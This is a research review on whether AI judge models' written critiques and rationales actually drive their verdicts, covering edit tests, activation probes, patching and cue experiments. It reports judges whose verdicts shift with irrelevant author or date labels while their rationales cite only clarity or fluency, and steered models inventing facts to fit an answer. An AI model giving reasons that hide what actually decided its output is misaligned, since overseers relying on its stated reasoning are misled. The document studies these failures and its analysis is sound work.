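To record where the answer appears, the experimenter finds every sentence that states or strongly implies a verdict. The experimenter can then delete those sentences or vary them independently of the reasons, as in Garcia's experiment with answer lines. Varying them in the seasons example gives four critiques, two whose reasons and conclusion favor the same response (A in one, B in the other) and two whose reasons and conclusion disagree. If the verdict follows the conclusion in the last two, a simple edit test would have overestimated the influence of the reasons.

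Editing each part in turn matters when a critique contains several complaints, because the judge may rely on only one of them. If it relies on one of five, deleting that complaint would change the verdict a great deal, and deleting any other would change nothing. Averaging over all deletions would then suggest that the verdict depends weakly on the whole list, when it depends strongly on one complaint.

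The edit test needs further controls because of the problems described above. Regenerating the verdict from the unedited critique measures chance variation. Paraphrasing the critique neutrally, so that the words change but the claims don't, measures how much the verdict depends on phrasing. Someone also has to check the rewritten critiques by hand, because a model told to alter only the tone may alter the claims too, as the Agueda example shows. Probabilities are better than labels wherever the experimenter can obtain them.

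None of these controls resolves the conflict between following a critique and resisting a false one. To resolve it, the experimenter also has to edit the response. For example, Response A could give the tilt correctly as 23.4 degrees or wrongly as 32, and the critique could include or omit a complaint about a wrong figure.

| | Critique complains about the figure | Critique does not complain |
|---|---|---|
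| Response A says 23.4 degrees | The complaint is false | Nothing to complain about |
| Response A says 32 degrees | The complaint is true | The critique misses a real error |

If the complaint makes the judge mark Response A down in the first row, the judge follows its critique even when the critique is false. If the judge marks Response A down only in the second row, with or without the complaint, its verdict depends on the response and not on the complaint. The most reassuring result would be a judge that lowers its preference for Response A much more when the complaint is present and true than when the complaint is false or the error goes unmentioned, because that judge both uses its critique and checks it. A single edit to the critique, with the response unchanged, tests only the first row.

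The extra conditions multiply the number of judge runs, which may be one reason published tests are simpler. Designers can avoid part of the problem by calculating the score directly from the listed errors, though this reduces agreement with human ratings.

### Newer judges and reinforcement learning

Terentowicz and colleagues tested three judges, all from 2024. These were general-purpose models given a prompt, and they wrote the error list without the long hidden reasoning that many current judges produce first. None was a generative reward model trained by reinforcement learning to give correct verdicts. Searches of the preprint literature up to October 2026 found no study that repeats the test on newer judges or on generative reward models of this kind, so there is no known figure for how often editing these models' critiques changes their verdicts. Such a study may exist under different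 terminology.

Recent research on these models measures other things, such as whether the critique logically agrees with the verdict, which Zhang and colleagues checked. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) score a judge's rationale on whether its claims are sound, whether it covers the important differences between the responses, and whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. For the last of these, they calculate the least support the verdict could have, given everything the rationale establishes. A high score means that a reader who accepted the rationale ought to reach the same verdict, but it doesn't show that the judge reached the verdict that way. A judge that chose Response A for its length could still score well on all three with a rationale about the tilt of the Earth's axis.

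The nearest evidence comes from Han and colleagues' tests of 12 reasoning models, several of them released in 2025. One of the seven tasks resembles judging, since the model decides whether a scientific paper is acceptable. The models passed the combined measure of consistency and influence in 58% of the usable cases. However, fewer than half of the cases were usable, because in the rest the model's original verdict already agreed with the inserted flawed argument, leaving it nothing to disagree with. Results on this task also varied from 47% to 98% between models, excluding one that often produced no reasoning.

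Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same model with different training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs, left the pass rate about the same or slightly lower. Adding reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers reduced it from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Generative reward models often get similar training, with the correct verdict in place of the correct answer, so there is reason to expect the same decline in them. However, the comparison covers only two small model families, and neither consisted of judges. Some of the decline might also come from models getting better at catching mistakes, because a model that finds the flaw and returns to its original answer also fails the combined measure.

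Commercial models are harder to test. Han and colleagues note that providers often protect the reasoning text, for instance with a signature that reveals any change, so an experimenter can't edit it and have the model continue. When the team instead supplied the flawed reasoning in a separate turn of the conversation, the models often treated it as something the user had written.

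## Has the judge decided before it writes the critique?

A judge that keeps its verdict after an experimenter rewrites its critique may have picked a winner as soon as it had read the two responses, then written a critique to fit. An edit test can't confirm this because it records only the final verdict. Researchers with access to a model's internal computation can look for the verdict before the critique is written.

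A verdict can come early in two senses. The judge might reach it before writing the critique. The model also computes each token through a stack of layers, often 30 or more, so the verdict might appear in a middle layer before the last layer outputs it. Whether a critique is a post-hoc rationalization depends on the order of the text, but much of the evidence from inside judges concerns the order of the layers.

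### Reading a preference from the activations

At each token, every layer of the model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as which response is better. If the probe does well on pairs outside its training data, the activations contain that information. Another tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's activations, which gives a rough idea of what the model would output if its computation stopped there.

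Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, used both tools on judges with openly available parameters. They tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse response looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels on 45.6% of pairs, slightly below chance, even after averaging over both orders of presentation. A probe trained on the same judges' activations and some of the human labels agreed on 84.6%. The probe might have learned only that shorter responses tend to win on this benchmark, so Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for one trained on shuffled labels.

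This probe predicts the human's preference, not the judge's verdict. Its success means that a judge's activations can contain enough information to identify the right answer even when the judge writes the wrong letter. The probe's advantage over the written verdicts was large only where surface features predicted the human label. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness where length doesn't predict the label, the simpler of the two probes beat the raw verdicts by about one percentage point.

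### Changing the verdict by patching

A probe can find information that has no effect on the verdict. To find out which activations do have an effect, Mukherjee and Sitaram used patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. They did this with 41 judges:

1. Give the judge a pair of responses and record its verdict.
2. Give it the same pair in the opposite order and save the activations at the position where it is about to give its verdict.
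3. Repeat the first run, but at one chosen layer replace the activations at that position with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers continue from there.
4. Check whether the verdict has changed.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tried ten depths in each judge, with 8 to 12 pairs per judge, and counted a depth as decisive if patching there changed the verdict on more than half of the pairs. The median shallowest decisive depth was 0.58 of the way through the layers, while the logit lens first showed the final verdict at 0.91. In a 32-layer model, those are roughly layers 19 and 29. Patching worked at an earlier layer than the lens in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. The researchers' explanation is that a middle layer can hold the deciding information in a form that later layers can use but the lens can't yet read. The 0.58 is only approximate because they tested so few depths and pairs.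 It also doesn't apply when judges score a single response against a rubric, where the decisive depth was between 0.9 and 1.0.

These results don't show whether the judge reaches its verdict before or after writing a critique. The layers all belong to the computation at a single position in the text, so 0.58 does not mean 58% of the way through a critique. If the judge has already written a critique by that position, the activations there can include whatever the critique contributed. Mukherjee and Sitaram do list a value of about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit" (CoT is chain of thought) in a table of judges' failings, but they don't explain how they measured it, so it is weak evidence.

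### Decodable, influential and used

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims about information inside a judge. It is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. It influences the verdict if changing the activations changes the verdict. It is used if the judge relied on it to reach its own verdict. They claim to have shown the first two and say they haven't shown the third.

The third claim doesn't follow from the second because patching replaces all the activations at a position, and these may represent accuracy, length and order at once. If the verdict flips, something in those activations affected it, but the experiment doesn't identify what. Across judges, the earliest point at which patching could flip a judge's verdict also did not predict how much a probe improved on that judge (rank correlation 0.06).

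Another of their results supports the same conclusion. They found a direction in the activations that represents length, and removing it lowered the judges' bias toward long responses from 0.41 to −0.11 on their measure. Agreement with human labels didn't improve, though it should have if length bias were all that kept the judges from using the better information inside them. The method is still useful for auditing because it can expose a preference for long answers that no critique mentions.

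Probes on judges that write some reasoning first have the same limit. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) asked four small judges for brief reasoning, a confidence score and then a verdict. They recorded the activations just before the verdict and trained a probe to predict whether the judge would prefer the other response if the order were swapped. The judges switched on 31% to 50% of 534 pairs. The probe's AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.85, where AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen pair that flips above one that doesn't, and 0.5 is guessing. The probe beat a predictor built from the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of the verdict letters, the lengths of the responses and the judge's first choice. The activations therefore contained information about order-dependence that the judge's stated confidence did not fully capture. But Shaik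 and colleagues also claim only that this information is decodable, and because they measured after the reasoning, they can't tell whether the judge had settled on its verdict before reasoning.

### Probes before the first word of reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested whether models have an answer before they reason by probing them before they wrote anything, though on general yes-or-no questions and not on judging. Five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters decided, for example, whether a sentence about sports was plausible or whether a historical statement contained an anachronism. A probe at the last token of the prompt, right after "Let's think step by step:", predicted the answer the model would eventually give. Its AUROC was at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms and on judgments of social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning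 improved accuracy most. Apparently these models often had an answer ready when the question was easy to answer at once, and worked more of it out in writing when it wasn't.

The experimenters then steered the model by adding the probe's direction to its activations while it reasoned. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Some steered models invented facts to support their new answer. In one case, a model that had reasoned from a true premise to the right answer wrote, under steering, that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A judge with an early preference might similarly fabricate faults in the losing response. But comparing two long responses may be more like logical deduction than like spotting an anachronism, in which case less of the verdict would be settled at the start.

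### What the verdict token can reveal

The probabilities that a judge gives to the verdict letters are easier to obtain than activations, but those at the first token may not reflect the judge's initial opinion, because some judges don't start with a verdict. Villuri and colleagues told five judges to answer with exactly one character. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini nearly always started with a verdict, but three Qwen3 judges didn't on 12% to 49% of pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of mostly technical questions. The rate depended heavily on the labels and the benchmark. Qwen3-8B started with a verdict in both orders on 51% of JudgeBench pairs when the labels were X and Y, and on 68% when they were 1 and 2. On LLMBar, with X and Y, it did so every time.

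Software can force a judge to choose a letter by considering only the probabilities of the two permitted labels. Villuri and colleagues did this on the 924 pairs where the Qwen3 judges would have begun with something other than a label. Swapping the two responses reversed the judge's preference on 89.7% of them, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write before answering. In 827 of the 829 reversals, the forced letter was the label of whichever response came first. On these pairs, the judge had a bias toward the first position and no early decision about the responses that forcing a letter could reveal.

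Even a judge that opens with a letter sometimes concludes with the other one. The rate ranged from 0 of 300 pairs for Llama to 15 of 271 for Qwen3-4B. These judges had at most 8 billion parameters, and their optional long reasoning was switched off.

Measuring at the verdict word instead causes a different problem, because nearly all the probability can already be on one verdict. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied judges that check factual claims against evidence and may answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient. The judges often picked a side when the dataset's label was "conflicting". To find out whether "conflicting" had been a close second, Xu measured the probabilities at the verdict word for one judge, gpt-oss-120b. Across 279 responses, the median probability of the verdict it gave was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In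 the 57 cases where it wrongly picked a side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens.

Xu attributes the judge's near-certainty at the verdict to the required format, which puts the reasoning first. By the time the judge reaches the verdict, its critique has already picked a winner, and the verdict token repeats that choice. Near-certainty at this point therefore doesn't show whether the judge decided before the first word or in the last sentence. Edit tests can compare verdict probabilities because labels are coarse, but this helps less when the critique has already announced the winner, since that can push the probabilities almost to 0 or 1. A reward based on the verdict token's probability would have the same weakness and might barely distinguish a close comparison from an easy one.

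### Verdicts with and without written reasoning

Another approach is to ask for the verdict with no critique and see whether it changes. Villuri and colleagues did this by forcing a verdict. In seven of their ten combinations of judge, benchmark and labels, the forced verdict and the verdict given after the judge could write freely differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the rate at which verdicts reversed when the responses were swapped differed by up to 22 points. Writing changed many verdicts without making the judges right more often, because on the pairs where the two methods disagreed, the judges were near chance either way. Equal accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a critique did nothing, and the verdicts need to be compared pair by pair.

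In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model to produce a short series of vectors before its verdict instead of a written assessment of each criterion. They compared it with a judge that wrote its evaluations and had the same base model and the same 35,612 training records. With 8 billion parameters and a majority vote over five runs, the vector-based judge averaged 69.0% accuracy across eight benchmarks and the writing judge 68.1%. With 4 billion parameters, the figures were 67.8% and 67.0%. The vector-based judge therefore didn't need to write out its evaluation to reach that level of accuracy. But it still computes in steps, and Yuan and colleagues trained it on compressed versions of written evaluations, so their result doesn't show that a judge can reach the same verdicts immediately after reading the responses.

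Xu tested the effect of extra writing by having judges list the evidence for and against a claim, then give a verdict with that list in front of them. The table shows how often they picked a side when the dataset's label was "conflicting", and how often they wrongly answered "conflicting" when the evidence pointed one way.

| Judge | Picked a side, no list | Picked a side, with list | Wrongly "conflicting", no list | Wrongly "conflicting", with list |
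|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18% | 9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 22% | 5% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 39% | 4% | 4% |

A fourth judge, Mistral Small 4, showed no reliable change. The lists clearly affected the other three, but much of the effect on GPT-5.6 Terra was a general shift toward "conflicting", whether or not that was right. Only gpt-oss-120b improved without getting measurably worse elsewhere. The judges also gave verdicts against their own lists. GPT-5.6 Terra had listed opposing evidence in 18 of the 27 cases where it still picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of 33. Some of these verdicts may be reasonable, since a judge can list an item and then consider it weak, but a reader who saw only the list would often have expected a different verdict.

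### Why an early leaning does not make the critique idle

Even if a probe could predict a judge's verdict before it wrote anything, and the judge usually gave the same verdict with no critique, the critique might still matter, because it could overturn that early verdict. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports that replacing models' reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need their reasoning. Substituting misleading reasoning, however, made every model change more than half of its answers about anachronisms, the task where reasoning had helped least. A judge might likewise lean toward Response A from the start and still abandon it if its critique turned up a serious error in A.

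A judge's initial leaning can also be weak or strong. A probe's AUROC measures how well it ranks questions by their likely answers, so it can be high even when the model is far from certain about many of them. If a judge gives Response A a 65% chance at the start and 98% after the critique, a probe could detect the initial leaning, but much of the final confidence came from the critique.

The judge's leaning may also affect its verdict through the critique. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* kept steering the models while they wrote, so when a model invented a fact and then gave the answer that fact supported, the invented fact may have helped produce the answer. Similarly, if a judge looks for faults only in the shorter response, a probe would detect its leaning even though its verdict depends on the faults it lists.

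### Tracking the verdict sentence by sentence

A better measurement tracks the verdict's probability as the critique progresses. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) developed this method for mathematics, logic and science questions in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its answer and confidence. They also did this with no reasoning.

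Confidence usually made one large jump. In gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on mathematics problems, the largest increase from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary. This boundary came after 43–68% of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, depending on the dataset, and often after only 13–23% of a Gemma model's. The text after the boundary often included language of doubt and rechecking, but the answer hardly ever changed.

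They then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and in 95% if they came after it. With half of the numbers changed, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. Changing half of the numbers in the later text therefore changed the answer in more than a quarter of runs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this text has little or no effect. However, the later text may restate the answer, so in some of these runs the model could have copied an altered version of it.

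For a judge comparing two responses, the quantity to track is the probability of the same response after each sentence of the critique:

pᵢ = P(the judge prefers A | question, responses, first i sentences)

Here p₀ is the probability with no critique. In the seasons example, three invented judges could write the same critique and give the same verdict, A, but produce different curves.

| Text the judge has written | First judge | Second judge | Third judge |
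|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| "Both responses answer the question." | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| "B wrongly blames distance from the Sun." | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| "A correctly explains the tilt." | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The critique had almost no effect on the first judge's verdict. A probe would detect the second judge's early leaning, but the complaint about distance still made the verdict it favored considerably more likely. The same complaint reversed the third judge's verdict. An edit test that records only the final letter might not distinguish the first two judges.

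The method needs some changes before it suits judges. Scalena and colleagues discarded cases that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and cases where reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. A study of judges has to keep these cases, because they are where a critique is most likely to have no effect on the verdict. Cutting a critique short also forces a verdict that the judge may not have reached yet, and the Qwen3 judges' habit of choosing the first position shows how misleading such a verdict can be. Presenting the responses in both orders and averaging each response's probability across the two would reduce the problem.

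A flat curve shows that the judge didn't need the critique it wrote on that occasion. A different critique might still have changed the verdict, so researchers should combine the curve with an edit test. A jump at a sentence shows that the verdict depended on something in that sentence, but if the sentence names the winner, the judge may only be copying the name into its verdict. For a judge with hidden reasoning, the first measurement has to come before that reasoning.

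## Do rationales mention the irrelevant details that sway a verdict?

Edit tests look for a rationale's effect on the verdict, while cue tests check whether the rationale mentions a detail that affected the verdict. Researchers keep the responses the same, swap a cue such as an author label, and ask for the verdict again. If the verdict changes, the cue influenced it, and a complete rationale would mention it. The method needs no access to a model's activations or probabilities, so it also works on commercial judges.

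In the seasons example, suppose Responses A and B explain the tilt of the Earth's axis about equally well. The prompt dates Response A to 2025 and Response B to 1950, and the judge picks A because it is "clearer". When the experimenter swaps the dates, the judge picks B because it is "clearer". Either rationale would satisfy a reader who saw it alone, so the reader would have to compare the two verdicts to see that the dates decided them.

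### Six judges and six kinds of label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *The Judge Who Never Admits* on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B. They used 100 pairs of responses from ELI5, a dataset of answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and 100 pairs from LitBench, a dataset of short creative writing. The labels gave each response an invented source (human, human expert, language model or unknown), date (1950 or 2025), or author's age, gender, ethnicity or education.

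Each judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped and the responses in the same order, so a habit of choosing the first response affects both runs equally and cancels out. The judge returned the number of the response it preferred and a brief reason. Marioriyad and colleagues then calculated a verdict shift rate, which measures how much the labels moved the verdicts, and a cue acknowledgment rate, the share of rationales that explicitly refer to the label.

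The table shows some of the results, with shifts in percentage points. A positive shift means the judge favoured the label named first.

| Labels | Dataset | Judge | Verdict shift | Rationales mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | ELI5 | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| 2025 or 1950 | ELI5 | Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% |
| 2025 or 1950 | ELI5 | Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% |
| 2025 or 1950 | LitBench | Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% |
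| 2025 or 1950 | LitBench | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Human or language model | LitBench | Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% |
| Educated or uneducated | LitBench | Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13% |
| Old or young author | LitBench | Claude 3 Haiku | 29 | 0% |
| Black or White author | ELI5 | Qwen3-235B | −3 | 46% |

Averaged over all judges and labels, verdicts shifted by about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench, while rationales mentioned the label 10% of the time on ELI5 and 2% on LitBench. Rationales almost never mentioned labels that named a human or a machine as the author. They never mentioned gender labels, but those had little consistent effect on the verdicts.

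An earlier, smaller study, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with source and date labels on the same two datasets. No rationale mentioned a label in any condition. The rationales instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

Among the exceptions in the later study, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its ELI5 rationales but in none of its LitBench rationales, although its verdicts shifted by 37 points on ELI5 and 31 on LitBench. Qwen3 showed a similar drop in mentions. This may be because the date sounds like a legitimate reason for judging a factual answer, which can go out of date, but not for judging a story. If so, whether a judge mentions a label depends partly on how legitimate the label sounds as a reason, and not just on how much it affected the verdict.

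This also raises doubt about whether the labels are irrelevant. A judge that can't check every claim has some reason to trust an expert, or to distrust a science answer dated 1950. But a judge that uses a label for a good reason can give that reason. Marioriyad and colleagues ask only that a faithful judge either ignore the label or attribute the change in its verdict to it.

### How the two rates are calculated

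The required output lists the choice before the reason, so the study tests how judges explain a verdict they have already given. Many generative reward models write the critique first, so a label could affect their verdict by changing what they write about each response. The rates in the table don't show how often these models would mention the label. The prompt also asked for a brief explanation, so a judge with several reasons had to leave some out, but brevity may not explain why judges so often omitted the reason that changed the verdict.

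A second weakness of the acknowledgment rate is that it averages over every pair, including those where the label made no difference and the rationale need not mention it. On LitBench, the date labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 points. If exactly 16 of the 100 pairs changed, a judge that mentioned the date in those 16 rationales and no others would have an acknowledgment rate of 16%, not 100%.

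If no rationale mentions the label, then none of the rationales for the affected pairs does either. The 13% for Qwen3's education labels on LitBench also stays low when only the affected pairs are counted. Each pair has two rationales, so 13% is 26 of 200. The verdict changed for at least 74 pairs, which have 148 rationales, so the judge mentioned the label in at most 18% of the rationales for those pairs.

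The high rates are harder to interpret. Qwen3 mentioned the date in 114 of its 200 ELI5 rationales. If the verdict changed on 32 pairs, Qwen3 might have mentioned the date in all 64 rationales for those pairs or in none of them. Judges can also mention a label often when it shifts their verdicts little or not at all. Qwen3 mentioned the ethnicity labels in 46% of ELI5 rationales and Gemma in 25%, with shifts of −3 and 0 respectively.

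Third, the paper defines the verdict shift rate in two ways. The text defines it as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, and the captions define it as how often the judge picks the first response under one labelling minus how often it does under the other. The tables must use the captions' definition, because they contain negative values and a share can't be negative.

In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o chose the first response in 72 of 100 ELI5 pairs when that response was labelled 2025 and in 42 when it was labelled 1950, a difference of 30. If every change favoured the newer label, 30 verdicts changed. But changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the number could be as high as 86. The difference measures a consistent preference for one label and gives only a minimum for the number of affected verdicts. The small gender shifts therefore rule out a strong general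 preference for male or female authors, but a judge could still have favoured women on some topics and men on others.

An experimenter can fix the last two problems by recording the verdict without labels and examining only the cases where adding a label changed it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses a similar restriction for judges that identify which step of a failed run contains the error. The experimenters keep the records where the judge named the step a cue pointed to, move the cue without moving the error, and count how often the judge's answer follows. Applied to rationales, the useful rate would be:

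acknowledgment when it matters = (changed verdicts whose rationale gives the label as a reason) / (all changed verdicts)

Counting mentions requires care, because a rationale might mention a label only to dismiss it. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) has a grading model quote every passage that refers to a planted hint, then classify the reasoning as not mentioning the hint, noticing it without using it, or using it to reach or justify the answer. The same three categories would show whether Qwen3's remarks about ethnicity were reasons for its verdicts or only disclaimers.

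### The same verdict with a different explanation

A label naming a summary's author can affect a judge's rationale even when it doesn't change the verdict. The judge might prefer the same summary either way, but praise it as "fluent" when the label names a language model and as "close to the source" when it names a simpler program. *Faithful or Fabricated?* measures changes in both the verdict and the rationale.

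The experimenters had five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compare two summaries of the same document. In most experiments the two summaries were paraphrases written by the same language model, so neither was clearly better. One had the label "LLM" and the other "TradML", for traditional software that builds a summary by copying sentences. The experimenters compared five conditions:

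- Blind: the judge sees no labels.
- Truth: the judge sees the labels designated as correct.
- Flip: the judge sees those labels reversed.
- Placebo: the judge sees a badge that looks credible but carries no information.
- Reveal-After: the judge gives a verdict with the reversed labels, then sees the correct ones and can revise it.

A language model wrote both summaries in the paraphrased pairs, so the label "Truth" is inaccurate there. This matters little for testing whether labels affect verdicts, but it means the judge never had a reason to favour one label.

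To measure how far explanations drift, the experimenters took the pairs where the judge gave the same verdict in the Blind and Flip conditions. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and compared the two:

drift = (1 − cos(e_Flip, e_Blind)) / 2

The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so drift runs from 0 to 1. The experimenters reported drift of 0.75 to 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting.

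These numbers are hard to believe. By the formula, a drift of 0.75 means a cosine of −0.5, so the vectors for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries would have to point in strongly opposed directions. Elsewhere in the paper, the same measure gives values between 0.08 and 0.28 after a change to a summary's style. The high values may come from a different calculation, perhaps the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines. The paper doesn't measure how much the explanations drift after a trivial change to the prompt, so the study can't separate an effect of the labels from ordinary rewording.

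A second measure scores an explanation 1 if its embedding is closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label, and 0 otherwise. Mistral-7B scored about 0.43 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.25 to 0.35, which the experimenters call the strongest alignment. The other judges scored 0.10 or less. But a judge whose explanations had nothing to do with the labels could score 0.5, so even the highest score isn't evidence of alignment without a baseline from explanations written with no labels. I would give these two results about rationales little weight.

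The results about verdicts are clearer, but the paper describes them inconsistently. When asked for a direct verdict, three of the five judges chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs under the Truth labels, although their choices had been split almost evenly without labels. Under the Flip labels, every judge still chose the first summary at least 75% of the time. If the "LLM" label had moved to the second summary, the judges weren't following that label, and having any labels at all may have pushed them towards the first summary. The main text calls this result negligible anchoring to the misleading label, but the appendix calls it strong anchoring.

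### Proof-Before-Preference

The same paper proposes a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge works in three steps:

1. It writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It gives no score or verdict.
2. The notes become fixed, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
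3. The scores produce a ranking, with equal weights unless someone specifies others, and the judge writes a justification that refers to the notes.

In symbols, if nᵢ,c is the note on summary i for criterion c, and w_c is the weight of that criterion, then:

score_c(sᵢ) = f_c(locked notes)

total(sᵢ) = Σ_c w_c · score_c(sᵢ)

The experimenters compared this with a direct verdict and with a prompt that tells the judge to consider the four criteria before deciding. The table shows how many times each judge chose the first summary in 1,000 paraphrased pairs, without labels and with the Truth labels, which mark that summary as "LLM".

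| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 → 1,000 | 97 → 680 | 34 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 → 860 | 110 → 660 | 37 → 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 → 1,000 | 206 → 920 | 93 → 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 → 750 | 168 → 867 | 58 → 68 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 → 1,000 | 142 → 805 | 50 → 51 |

Considering the criteria first seems to have made the judges more susceptible to labels, since the increases are larger in the middle column. Part of this is a ceiling effect, because a judge that already picks the first summary half the time can't increase by much more than 500, whereas criteria-first judges called most unlabelled pairs a tie and so could increase more. Even so, writing about sensible criteria did not stop the labels from swaying them.

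Proof-Before-Preference almost eliminated the effect. After the experimenters revealed the correct labels, judges given this prompt changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% under the other two prompts. The main reason is that the judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties. They were probably right, since two people who independently compared 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But so many ties leave few decisions for a label to influence, and the method still needs testing on pairs with a real but modest difference in quality. The paper's comparisons between language-model summaries and traditional ones don't provide that test, because the judges preferred the language model's summary at least 97% of the time.

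The remedy is also weaker than its name suggests. The judge sees the labels while it writes its notes, so it could look harder for faults in the "TradML" summary, and locking the notes would preserve that bias. The judge also seems to see the summaries when it scores them, and it is only instructed to use nothing but the notes. Hiding the labels would be a simple improvement, but it works only for cues the experimenter knows about.

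Two further experiments used cues in the text itself. The experimenters padded one summary with redundant sentences or rewrote it in a more confident tone, then checked whether the rationale echoed the change, for instance by praising "detail" in the padded one. With padding, 48% to 70% of criteria-first rationales echoed the change, compared with 30% to 55% of direct rationales and 15% to 26% of those written under Proof-Before-Preference. Fewer verdicts, at most 14%, moved towards the padded summary.

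The paper acknowledges that it covers only summarization, that it reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds, and that its measures of explanations depend on the scoring method. It also describes stability under label changes as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. A judge that always preferred the longer summary, regardless of labels, would pass a test of this stability whatever reasons its rationales gave.

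### Does silence make a rationale unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can omit a cue and still be faithful. A model's computation involves many factors, and any written account has to compress them, so an account may be incomplete without being false. They tested this on models answering questions, not on judges, but their argument applies to any written reasoning.

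They added three kinds of hints: a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an answer. They examined only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, which avoids the averaging problem described above. For each of three small models, the reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of these cases, whatever the dataset or hint.

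Zaman and Srivastava then checked whether reasoning that did not mention the hint still affected the answer. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with the black-squares hint. They also sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. With the other two hints, it barely rose. They conclude that many of the failures to mention the professor hint come from incomplete reporting, since the hint is more likely to appear when more samples are taken.

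I find the sampling argument weak, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of samples whenever a mention is possible. If each sample had an independent 5% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 samples would include at least one mention 56% of the time. The language model that detected mentions was also unreliable. According to the paper, only 36% of the cases it flagged were real mentions, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Repeated false alarms could also raise the curve, although they wouldn't easily explain why it stayed flat for the other two hints.

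Their stronger evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let P be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = P(hint, reasoning written without the hint) − P(no hint, reasoning written without the hint)

indirect effect = P(no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − P(no hint, reasoning written without the hint)

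With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, so the hint's influence passed through the reasoning even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. Results were more mixed for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, whose indirect effect was negative with the metadata hint.

The same calculation would work for a judge that writes its critique first. In a hypothetical case, the judge gives Response A a 60% chance of winning with no labels. Adding an "expert" label to Response A but keeping the original critique raises the chance to 70%. Removing the label but using the critique the judge wrote when it saw the label raises the chance from 60% to 85%. The direct effect is 10 points and the indirect effect is 25, so the label acts mainly by making the judge write a more favourable critique. That critique might list real merits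 without mentioning the label, and those merits would still have helped produce the verdict.

The defence doesn't fit the judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, who gave their reasons after choosing, so the labels could not have influenced their choices through those reasons. The reasons could still accurately describe impressions that the labels created, and Marioriyad and colleagues' results can't rule this out.

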